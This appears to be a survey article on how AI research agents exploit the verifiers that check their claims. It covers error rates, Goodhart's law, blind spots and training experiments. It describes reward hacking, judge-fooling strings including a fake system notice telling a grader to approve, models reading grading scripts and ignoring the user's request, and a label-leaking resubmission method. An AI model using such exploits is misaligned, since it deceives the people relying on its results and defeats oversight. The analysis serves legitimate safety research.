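# Exploiting the verifier: AI research agents that model and target the weaknesses of the system checking their claims

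## What it means to exploit a verifier

A research agent is an AI system that does research itself, whether by proposing ideas, running experiments, analysing results or writing them up. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the name to any system built on a language model that chooses its own next action within at least one of those stages. These agents can produce claims faster than people can redo the work behind them, so people who want to use the claims rely on a check that takes less work. The verifier is whatever performs that check. It may be a language model grading a paper, a program that scores predictions against an answer key, a proof checker, or a person. The agent submits a claim, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and a third party (an editor, a laboratory choosing a method to build on, another agent) relies on the verdict without repeating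 the work.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this sort in *Aligning Autoresearch*. Their agent built benchmarks (sets of test problems) and aimed for problems that other models fail. An agent with only that aim could set impossible problems, so a language model also judged each benchmark on five criteria, including correctness and feasibility, and the loop built only on versions that passed. The judge was the same model as the agent. If the judge passes impossible problems that look fair, the agent can get a benchmark accepted without making a good one.

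### True positives, false positives and soundness

Two rates describe a verifier. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of true claims that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of false claims that it accepts. Somebody has to choose what "true" means, and it has to match what the relying party wants certified. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive when the reasoning matters. In research, the reasoning usually matters. A claim is sound when the evidence or proof offered supports it.

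A verifier is sound only if its false positive rate (FPR) is exactly zero over every claim anyone could submit. No finite test establishes that. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built strict checkers for arithmetic answers, software tool calls and code. The checkers accepted none of the false submissions in the test set, but Ray warns that the result covers only those submissions.

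What the relying party wants to know is how likely an accepted claim is to be true. With π for the share of true claims among those submitted, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | accepted) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, if half the submitted answers are right, 71% of accepted answers are right. If only one in ten submitted answers is right, the figure falls to 22%.

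Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR Youden's index. When it is zero, the verdict carries no information. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a language model to spot four kinds of methodological flaw in AI-written research. They had planted some of the flaws themselves. When the model read only the paper, the index was close to zero, as it cleared 56% of the clean projects and 53% of the flawed ones. When it also had the run logs and code, it cleared 70% of the clean projects and 22% of the flawed ones.

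Both rates also depend on which claims the verifier receives. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. This is a reason to be wary of quoting a single error rate for a verifier.

Fixed programs and language models tend to make different errors. A program that compares an answer with a key mostly errs by rejecting right answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. A program that runs tests mostly errs by accepting code whose faults the tests do not reach. A language model can recognise a right answer in an odd format, and it can judge matters for which nobody has written a rule, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion.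 However, other features of the submission also affect its verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases, submitted without an answer, raised one large model's average false positive rate to 80.6%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based verifiers did better than rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers but were easier to game once another model trained against them.

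### The definition

An agent exploits a verifier when its claims are accepted because of the verifier's errors rather than because they are true, whether or not the agent intends this. Two conditions make this definition precise enough to test. First, the verifier accepts false or unsound claims from the agent. Second, some step in producing those claims, such as choosing among attempts, training, or wording, depends on the verifier's past or expected verdicts in a way that makes false acceptances more common.

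Ray measured the resulting gap in a toy setting. A simple search program filled in answer templates for arithmetic problems, kept the ones that a buggy checker rewarded, altered them and tried again. The checker had an ordinary bug: it took a number from anywhere in the response instead of from the marked final answer. By the last round, the search earned an average reward of 0.967 out of 1, but a strict checker passed only 15.4% of its answers. When trained against the strict checker, the same search scored 0.762 on both measures. The search program had no access to the checker's code. In a separate trial, random querying found an exploit within two attempts 94 times out of 100, but the pool of templates was small and fixed, so that speed is weak evidence about real agents.

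### Selection, learned tendency and explicit modelling

Exploitation comes in three grades, and selection requires the least from the agent. The agent makes many attempts, and only those the verifier accepts go forward. Suppose a verifier accepts every true answer and a fraction ε of false ones, and the agent solves a given problem on a fraction p of its attempts. The share of accepted answers that are false is then (1 − p)ε / ((1 − p)ε + p). With ε at 5%, that share is about 5% for a problem the agent solves half the time and 83% for one it solves once in a hundred tries. An agent that keeps sampling until something passes will get most of its late acceptances on problems it rarely solves.

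In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that a verifier had passed, and the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalized code that passed its tests but contained bugs, and found that repeated sampling soon brought diminishing and then negative returns.

Luo and colleagues found that two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose among candidate experiments using an internal scoring step that has access to results on the test data. Good practice is to hold those results back until the end. The researchers took five candidates ranked from best to worst and inverted their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the swap, but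 picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

A model develops a learned tendency to exploit a verifier when training has rewarded whatever passed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the standard method of training a model on human approval. After this training, the rate at which time-limited evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The models had become no better at the tasks, and nobody had tried to teach them persuasion. A model can have this kind of habit without thinking about the checker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped.

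In explicit modelling, the agent reasons about how the checker works and shapes its claim to fit. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, includes excerpts of such reasoning from a training version of the company's o3 model. Given a coding task it could not complete, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another scenario, it guessed that a language model might be scoring its answer for believability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that this reasoning is not harmful in itself. A model that works out how the checker operates but still does the job properly has not exploited it.

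Transcripts are a poor way to tell a habit from a model of the checker, because a system can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. A fixed habit would not change with the documents. They measured how far each copy's style followed what graders supposedly reward, and this trended upward over successive checkpoints of one o3 training run.

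The grades also differ in which errors they can exploit. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when it depends on nothing in the response except whether it is true, and systematic when it depends on some other property, such as format or a keyword. Selection can exploit both kinds, but training and reasoning can target only systematic errors, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

### Honest error, tampering and overfitting

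An agent that makes a mistake which the verifier then misses has not exploited anything, because nothing in its work followed the verdict. The finished papers may look identical. One way to separate the cases is to vary the incentive, as Luo and colleagues did. They gave Agent Laboratory two equally valid accuracy measures, one weighted by shape and one by colour, and corrupted the test labels so that one or the other came out lower. A system gaming its results would report the flattering measure. With the shape measure listed first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower. The researchers saw arbitrary choices and no evidence of deliberate misuse. (With the colour measure listed first and depressed, the system left it out in three runs of ten, which is too few to build on.)

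An agent that exploits a verifier changes what the verifier receives, whereas an agent that tampers with it changes the verifier itself, for example by overwriting the file that holds the tests. Gupta and Joshi's review includes a study in which a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. Removing write access prevents tampering but not exploitation. An agent that can edit the verifier could defeat it even if the verifier made no errors.

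Ordinary overfitting can occur even when the verifier has no fault. A method tuned to a finite sample fits that sample's quirks, and the scorer correctly measures its performance there. The mistake is treating that score as performance on new data, and running the same scorer on fresh data will expose it. Fresh data won't expose a systematic verifier error, because the verifier still applies the same faulty rule. Finding that error takes a different verifier or a person redoing the work. The distinction is less clear when an agent submits to one test set repeatedly, because the test set has then become the verifier and the agent is exploiting its sampling noise. A held-out check, whose data and verdicts the agent never sees while it works, guards against this. Li and colleagues kept some solver models outside their loop so that they could detect a benchmark that was hard only for the solvers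 the agent had watched.

### Goodhart's law

Exploiting a verifier is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four kinds, using a goal G and a measure M that stands in for it. For a research agent, G is the truth of the claim and M is the verifier's score.

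In the regressional kind, M equals G plus noise, so selecting the highest M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero, the expected G is a fixed fraction of M, var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)). Under these conditions the effect is fairly benign, because a higher score still means a better claim on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, G and M correlate negatively among the top scores, so selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

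The extremal kind appears when the search reaches claims unlike any that people tested the verifier on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares moving from regressional to extremal with moving from interpolation to extrapolation. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, uses basketball as an example. Height helps players, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Selection becomes extremal when there are very many attempts, and a learned tendency becomes extremal as training moves the agent's output away from ordinary work.

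Causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Most learned tendencies are failures of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be long. A learned scorer may then give credit for length, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better.

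The adversarial kind requires another party that knows the measure and arranges for its own goals to score well on it, which is explicit modelling. The 2022 work on reward models set this kind aside on the grounds that models of the time could not do it. The reasoning that OpenAI published four years later suggests that models now can.

The match is imperfect. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial kind concerns agents while the others concern statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves describe an adversary that does harm by causing one of the other three failures. They also classify the cobra effect as adversarial, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their model, the regulator's incentive adds the measure to the agent's own goals. Training an agent on a verifier's verdicts has much the same structure,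 though no one needs to be scheming, so a learned tendency operates through the causal kind of failure but originates as a cobra effect.

### Four hard cases

If an author rewrites a true paper more clearly and an AI reviewer that had rejected it now accepts it, there is no false acceptance and so no exploitation. It is less clear whether the habit of rewriting papers for the reviewer is exploitation. Clear writing helps a reader tell good evidence from bad, so over many papers it should raise the TPR and lower the FPR, whereas polish that would help a false paper equally raises both. Ding and colleagues cite audits in which AI reviewers penalised statements that disclose risks and rewarded confident overclaiming, so the easiest "clarification" is to cut the caveats. Doing so produces a different claim, one stronger than the evidence supports. A fabricated paper that an AI reviewer accepts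 is an extreme case of the same practice.

Reporting only the best of twenty random seeds is harder to classify. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and if results are normally distributed, the best of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, however good or bad the method is. The top score shows that one run in twenty reached it, not that the method generally does, and a verifier that sees only that run cannot tell that the other nineteen were left out. Whether this counts as exploitation therefore depends on what the paper discloses. Agents select the best seed without prompting, and those in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* then trained the next generation of models from it. Such selection is seldom detectable from the paper alone. Without logs or code, Luo and colleagues' auditor flagged 32% of projects with selective reporting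 and 25% of those without.

Resubmitting an unchanged method to a noisy scorer is the clearest of the four cases, although it involves no deceit and no theory of how the scorer works. The MATH-500 verifier has a false positive rate of 33.6%. If its errors are independent across submissions, a false claim has an 87% chance of passing at least once in five submissions. A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once, so Youden's index for "passed at least once" drops from 0.50 after one submission to 0.13 after five. An author who suspects a wrongful rejection has a fair reason to try again, but anyone relying on the result needs to know how many times the method was submitted. Resubmitting to a deterministic program gains nothing, because the verdict is the same each time.

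An honest author may pick up habits that reviewers like and still believe every claim they write. Under this definition, the author unknowingly exploits the reviewers if those habits make reviewers pass more of the author's unsound claims than they otherwise would. Models trained on human approval are in the same position. If the habits only make sound work easier to recognise, the author has become a better writer and is not exploiting the reviewers.

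### Whether intent matters to the person relying on the verdict

An agent's motive doesn't change how much to trust a particular verdict. Bayes' rule has no term for motive, and a laboratory that builds on a lucky seed loses as much as one that builds on a deliberate deception. It is fair to object that a word covering both is poorly suited to assigning blame, but someone deciding whether to trust a result doesn't need it for that.

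Intent matters more for predicting what happens next. Selection has less effect once someone counts the attempts, or applies a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's, the remedy that *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes for regressional failure. A learned habit stays the same when the verifier changes, so a new verifier has a fair chance of catching it, but an agent that models its checker can adapt to the change. In the same post, Garrabrant suggests hiding the measure from such an adversary but doubts that this would work against a very capable one. Intent also matters for how an agent behaves when it sees no check. Højmark and colleagues found that a late checkpoint's honesty in two tests depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. For an agent like that, a record of sound claims under one verifier is weak evidence about what it will submit to another.

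## Blind spots and which of them an agent finds

A blind spot is a kind of false or unsound claim that a given verifier accepts much more often than other false claims. For example, a verifier that accepts 5% of false claims overall might catch nearly every arithmetic error but accept most conclusions that rest on a weak comparison. The average false positive rate does not show blind spots, and it rises if the agent starts sending more claims of the kind the verifier misses.

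### What an accepted claim is worth

With p for the share of submitted claims that are true, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate, the Bayes formula given earlier puts the share of accepted claims that are true at

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true, p/(1 − p), by t/f, so this ratio measures how strongly acceptance supports the claim.

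With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a verifier checking 1,000 claims accepts 90 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones, so two-thirds of the accepted claims are true. If the agent's false claims drift into a blind spot where f = 0.6 and its true claims stay as they were, the verifier accepts 540 false claims instead of 45. The agent can also get more false claims accepted without changing them if the verifier's errors are independent across submissions. Suppose f is still 0.05 and the agent resubmits each rejected claim, up to ten submissions in all. A false claim is rejected all ten times with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about 40% of the false claims are accepted, along with practically all the true ones.

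| Situation | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission each, f = 0.05 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| False claims in a blind spot, f = 0.6 | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Up to ten submissions each, independent noise | 100 | 361 | 22% |

Even if only a tenth of the false claims drift into the blind spot and the rest still pass 5% of the time, the verifier accepts about 95 false claims, and slightly under half of what it accepts is true. In each of these cases, the agent has become no worse at research. The verifier has not changed either, so a test on the old mix of claims would still give an FPR of 5%.

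When agents can resubmit rejected claims, most of the harm comes from the later rounds. Of the claims accepted on the second attempt, 17% are true. On the third attempt only 2% are, because almost every true claim has already been accepted by then.

### Random and systematic error

The blind spot is a systematic error, while the repeated submissions exploit random ones. Each false claim has an acceptance probability q, the share of identical submissions of that claim that the verifier would accept. The FPR is the average of q across false claims. If the verifier's errors are pure noise, q is 5% for every false claim. If they are purely systematic, q is 1 for one false claim in twenty and 0 for the rest. These verifiers can't be distinguished by a single round of checking, because both accept about the same number of false claims, 45 out of 900.

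After k submissions of each false claim, the share accepted at least once is 1 minus the average of (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is a claim's chance of being accepted on a single submission. This share approaches 100% for the noisy verifier as k grows, stays at 5% for the systematic one, and falls in between for a mixture of the two. Adaptation works only on systematic error. If the agent learns which one in twenty false claims the systematic verifier accepts, it can in principle raise its success rate from 5% to 100% by submitting only those.

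Repeating the check and taking a majority vote reduces errors caused by noise. With three independent runs, the noisy verifier's FPR falls from 5% to 0.7% and its TPR rises from 90% to 97%, so 94% of accepted claims are true. In the blind spot, the same vote makes the results slightly worse, because a false claim with a 60% chance of passing one check has a 65% chance of passing at least two out of three.

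Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured the noise in AI reviewers in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, published in October 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the team collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, repeating each review ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%. Depending on the model, the scores stayed within one point of each other on 91.5% to 100% of papers.

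Voss takes this as a failure to meet the most basic requirement of a reviewer. That seems too harsh, because ten matches out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper would give the same score all ten times on only 57% of them. How much an author can gain by resubmitting depends on how many papers are within one point of the acceptance threshold.

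Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review submissions to ICLR 2027 on its four-point scale. Running four of the models a second time on 22 to 24 papers moved between one and five papers across the line between accept and reject. Changing the model version moved far more. Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% of 183 randomly drawn submissions on the accept side, while Opus 5.5 put 10% there; 95 papers moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by about as much on 60 submissions.

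The shift is systematic because it goes entirely one way, but Guo had no record of which papers were sound and so could not say which version was wrong. Much of the shift is a difference in strictness. On a separate set of 57 papers, the two Opus versions ranked the papers similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but disagreed about where to set the cutoff. Still, an author able to choose the version would have gained much more from doing so than from a second try with the same version.

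High repeatability is also a poor sign of accuracy, because a judge that rejects everything, or that always accepts the same bad argument, is perfectly repeatable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that sets agents open research problems, tested two models as judges over four runs each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra passed no submission through both of the first two stages of grading, which partly explains why its grades for the later stages never varied.

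Averaging several ratings from one model removes some noise but not the model's consistent errors. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older and much weaker model, rate about 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. Averaging the five ratings raised the rank correlation with the study's reference from 0.40 to 0.48. Agreement on which papers to reject rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding other models may not help, because they may share the blind spot. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) found that AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

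### From how much to which

Two older papers describe the total damage from verifier error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that the gap between a learned score and the real goal widens as a model optimises harder against the score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied an agent that does not learn but keeps generating programs until one passes a set of tests. This differs from resubmission because each attempt is a new program, which may have a bug the tests miss. If the tests pass 5% of incorrect programs and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten incorrect programs will pass about 40% of the time. Ten resubmissions succeed at the same rate when the verifier's errors are pure noise.

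Neither result identifies which flaw an agent will end up exploiting. A judge may have a dozen known flaws, and work from 2026 shows that ranking them by how often each fools the judge often puts the wrong one first. The same work shows that a better ranking is available before training begins.

### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with integer answers. Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A second language model, the judge, determined the entire score by comparing each response with the reference answer.

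A flawed pattern can spread under this kind of training only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates. With N responses per training step, a pattern that makes up a share p̂ of responses has an exposure of

N · p̂ · FPR,

where FPR is the judge's acceptance rate for that particular pattern. Exposure is the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect per step at the start of training. N was 256 in these experiments. A pattern that made up 2.13% of responses and fooled the judge 61% of the time had an exposure of 3.3, while one that fooled it 90% of the time but made up only 0.59% of responses had an exposure of about 1.4.

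The researchers tested seven judges on 471 problems, trying each of 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges. None of the patterns contains any mathematics. They include a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a thousand random characters, a fake system notice ordering the grader to approve, and a boast that the writer's "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer. The judges' blind spots differed widely. One small specialised verifier, xVerify, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. The much larger Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted any other pattern.

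Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the untrained model matched any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. In three control runs started from a model without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. To study exploitation, the researchers had to plant the patterns, so they first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples with each pattern. They made three starting models this way, and each pattern appeared at each dose in one of them. Since a judge's FPR for a pattern stayed the same while the dose changed, the design separates the effect of how often the model writes a pattern from the effect of how often the judge accepts it.

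Of the 36 main runs, 33 were seeded. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 100 problems, using a separate rule-based checker that gave no reward. They measured the share of outputs that showed a given pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited when that share rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation appeared in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure, the product of FPR and production rate, in all 12. It had the highest FPR in only 6, the highest production rate in only 2, and neither in 5. Exposure has a smaller advantage over FPR in predicting whether a model will exploit a pattern at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for FPR alone.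 A judge's FPR is therefore a good predictor of which flaws a model will exploit, but a poor predictor of which it will exploit first.

The 12 runs were not fully independent because they started from only three fine-tuned models. Six further runs, each with its own starting model, provided a cleaner test. The researchers planted two patterns in each run, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and a single rate predicted the other. They recorded the predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

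| Judge | Pattern | Share of responses | FPR | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast about algorithms | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty "explanation" | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty "explanation" | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
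| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs and gave a usable estimate of when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, exploitation began after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a fairly fixed number of rewards to take hold. The actual number ranged from 234 to 804 rewarded responses. In all six later runs, exploitation began within the predicted window but before its midpoint.

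Blocking a single pattern did not stop exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern rejected by rule, as if someone had patched the judge. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the pattern that won the original run won again. In the other two they blocked the original winner, which delayed exploitation by 10 and 20 steps, and then another pattern won. Exposure predicted three of the four winners, while FPR alone predicted none.

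### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases came from runs on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries before training. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the same share of flawed responses, 14.7%, in both sets. The difference in outcomes comes from how GRPO turns a reward into a change in the model.

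GRPO compares each response with the others in its group of eight. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

and the training step strengthens the response in proportion. When a lone brace is the only accepted response out of eight, its advantage is 2.47. When five correct answers pass alongside it, the figure is 0.54. On average, an accepted exploit on a hard problem counted for about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

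The rejected exploits matter too, since training pushes the model away from them. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses in general. In the early steps the vulnerable judges passed 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A pattern that passes 61% of the time is a great success in the first setting and no better than average in the second. This also helps to explain the one wrong prediction in the blocking experiment. Exposure had favoured the fake system notice, but the judge accepted the notice 30% of the time against 26% for ordinary responses, which left it almost no advantage to grow on. (A score corrected for this margin demoted the notice but still picked the wrong winner.)

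The hard and easy sets came from different sources, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of difficulty. The way the advantage is calculated still gives good reason to believe that difficulty matters. If the same mechanism holds for research agents, training on a flawed judge is riskiest on the open problems where people most want the agents' help, because honest attempts at those problems seldom earn a competing reward.

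### Why the more accurate judge fared worse

*From Accuracy to Robustness* left a puzzle about two of these judges, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a verifier that researchers made by fine-tuning it. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate, but a model in training exploited it and not the original.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar result. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned verifier's average accuracy across right and wrong answers was 97.9%, against 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, against 37%. The starting models were identical, so these higher false positive rates alone caused the additional exploited runs. The accuracy test missed this weakness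 because it used the model's ordinary answers, which almost never look like these strings.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it will treat kinds of answers it has rarely or never been given. High accuracy does not imply that a judge is easier to exploit, however. xVerify was the most accurate of the four main judges, at 98.5%, and no run exploited it.

### Why a second pattern can take over

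Exposure describes the model at the start of training, and a pattern's early lead does not last. In six runs, a second pattern rose after the first had taken hold, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the lone brace took hold at step 40 in both runs. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced the brace by the end of each.

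The group average explains the change. At first most responses fail, so almost any exploit beats the average, and the one that earns a reward most often becomes dominant. Once the lone brace makes up most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches the brace's own 69%. The brace then has no advantage, but an occasional "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, still beats the average. An honest attempt at a hard problem, which succeeds about one time in six, now falls far below it. The model can switch to a stronger exploit only if it still produces that exploit occasionally. In one run against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the empty "explanation" was the stronger exploit, but it disappeared from the model's output before it could be reinforced, and the boast remained dominant.

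The judge's false positive rate matters more as training goes on. Early in training, the model exploits a flaw it often comes across by chance, but with more training it can switch to the one that works most reliably.

### How far this carries over to research

These experiments differ greatly from an agent submitting papers. The trained model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Its answers were integers, and the judge compared short strings with a reference, whereas a reviewer of a research claim usually has no reference and must weigh an argument. The researchers already knew the patterns and could detect them by rule. A more capable model may find flaws that nobody has listed. Researchers can't calculate exposure for a pattern they haven't thought to count, so exposure is also of limited use for screening a judge before training.

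The need to plant the patterns is perhaps the limit least likely to carry over to research agents. A model solving a sum has little reason to write a lone brace, but research agents already take some shortcuts unprompted, such as the selection by test results that Luo and colleagues observed. The starting rate of such flaws may be high enough that the judge's FPR determines which ones an agent finds. Nobody has yet measured both rates for a set of research flaws and then trained an agent to see which it exploits.

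In a case from Meta, exploitation arose in a richer task than arithmetic. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out errands on a simulated phone, such as rescheduling a viewing or finding which contact appears most often in a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, including messages to the user, with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details like an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text.

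When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as the training reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one example, it said it had found the user's most common contact, but in place of the name it wrote nested template code for counting calendar events. Such answers overwhelmed the model judge, which passed them. This happened in search tasks, where the final message is the only action to check, so the exact checks could test little and the result depended almost entirely on the model judge.

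The researchers fixed the problem by adding a second check, in which the language model judges the style of the message whatever the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no figures. The new check also relies on a model's judgment, so it may have blind spots of its own. Lyu and colleagues' blocked runs are another reason for caution, because the next exploit appeared within a few dozen steps.

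The exact checks are probably the more robust part of the defence. In a sample of 450 hand-labelled attempts, 53% of those a language model accepted on its own were correct, compared with 99% of those accepted by the full verifier, which combines the model with the exact checks. Together with the other rates that Froger and colleagues report, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 33% for the model alone and below 1% for the full verifier. Both rates are specific to that sample, and an agent trained against the verifier would soon produce different attempts.

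## How an agent comes to know its verifier

An agent needs information about a verifier to target its systematic errors. It can get this from training against the verifier, scores on repeated submissions, the verifier's code or instructions, or general knowledge of how such checkers behave. The people running the check can limit access to scores and hide the code, but they can't easily remove what a model learned in training.

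### The channels

Training can fit a model to its verifier even when the model has no notion of a checker, as with the lone brace. In more capable models, training seems to produce something closer to knowledge of the verifier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews evidence from several developers, including Anthropic's measurements on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to cheat in and harder ones. When Anthropic's researchers pushed against the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour shifted and its training reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on the representation.

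Developers can also deliberately train such knowledge into a model. To test auditing methods, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built and released a model that exploits the biases of reward models (the learned scorers used in training on human approval) and conceals that it does so. Their work shows that one model can do both, but not that ordinary training would produce these behaviours.

An agent that submits repeatedly can use its scores while it works, without any change to its weights. Even if each score is only an accuracy figure, it can reveal a lot about the answer key.

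An agent may also be able to read the verifier. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, intermediate training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 opened a grading script or otherwise searched for the grader in up to a third of samples. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Instructions can have a similar effect, because a briefing that lists what a reviewer will reject helps honest agents comply but also helps dishonest ones disguise what they are doing.

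General knowledge is the hardest source of information about a verifier to remove. Language models learn from text about benchmarks, unit tests and model judges, so an agent that has been told nothing can still make a fair guess at how someone will check its work. Højmark and colleagues report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to it. Such text may also affect how likely a model is to cheat. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training on documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack could raise or lower that tendency, although none of the documents demonstrated a hack.

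### How scores leak answers

Suppose a test set has N yes-or-no items and the agent learns its exact accuracy after each submission. When it changes one prediction and resubmits, the accuracy rises by 1/N if the old prediction was wrong and falls by 1/N if it was right, so each extra query reveals one label. After N − 1 such changes, each for a different item, the agent can work out the last label from the total number of right answers in its first submission.

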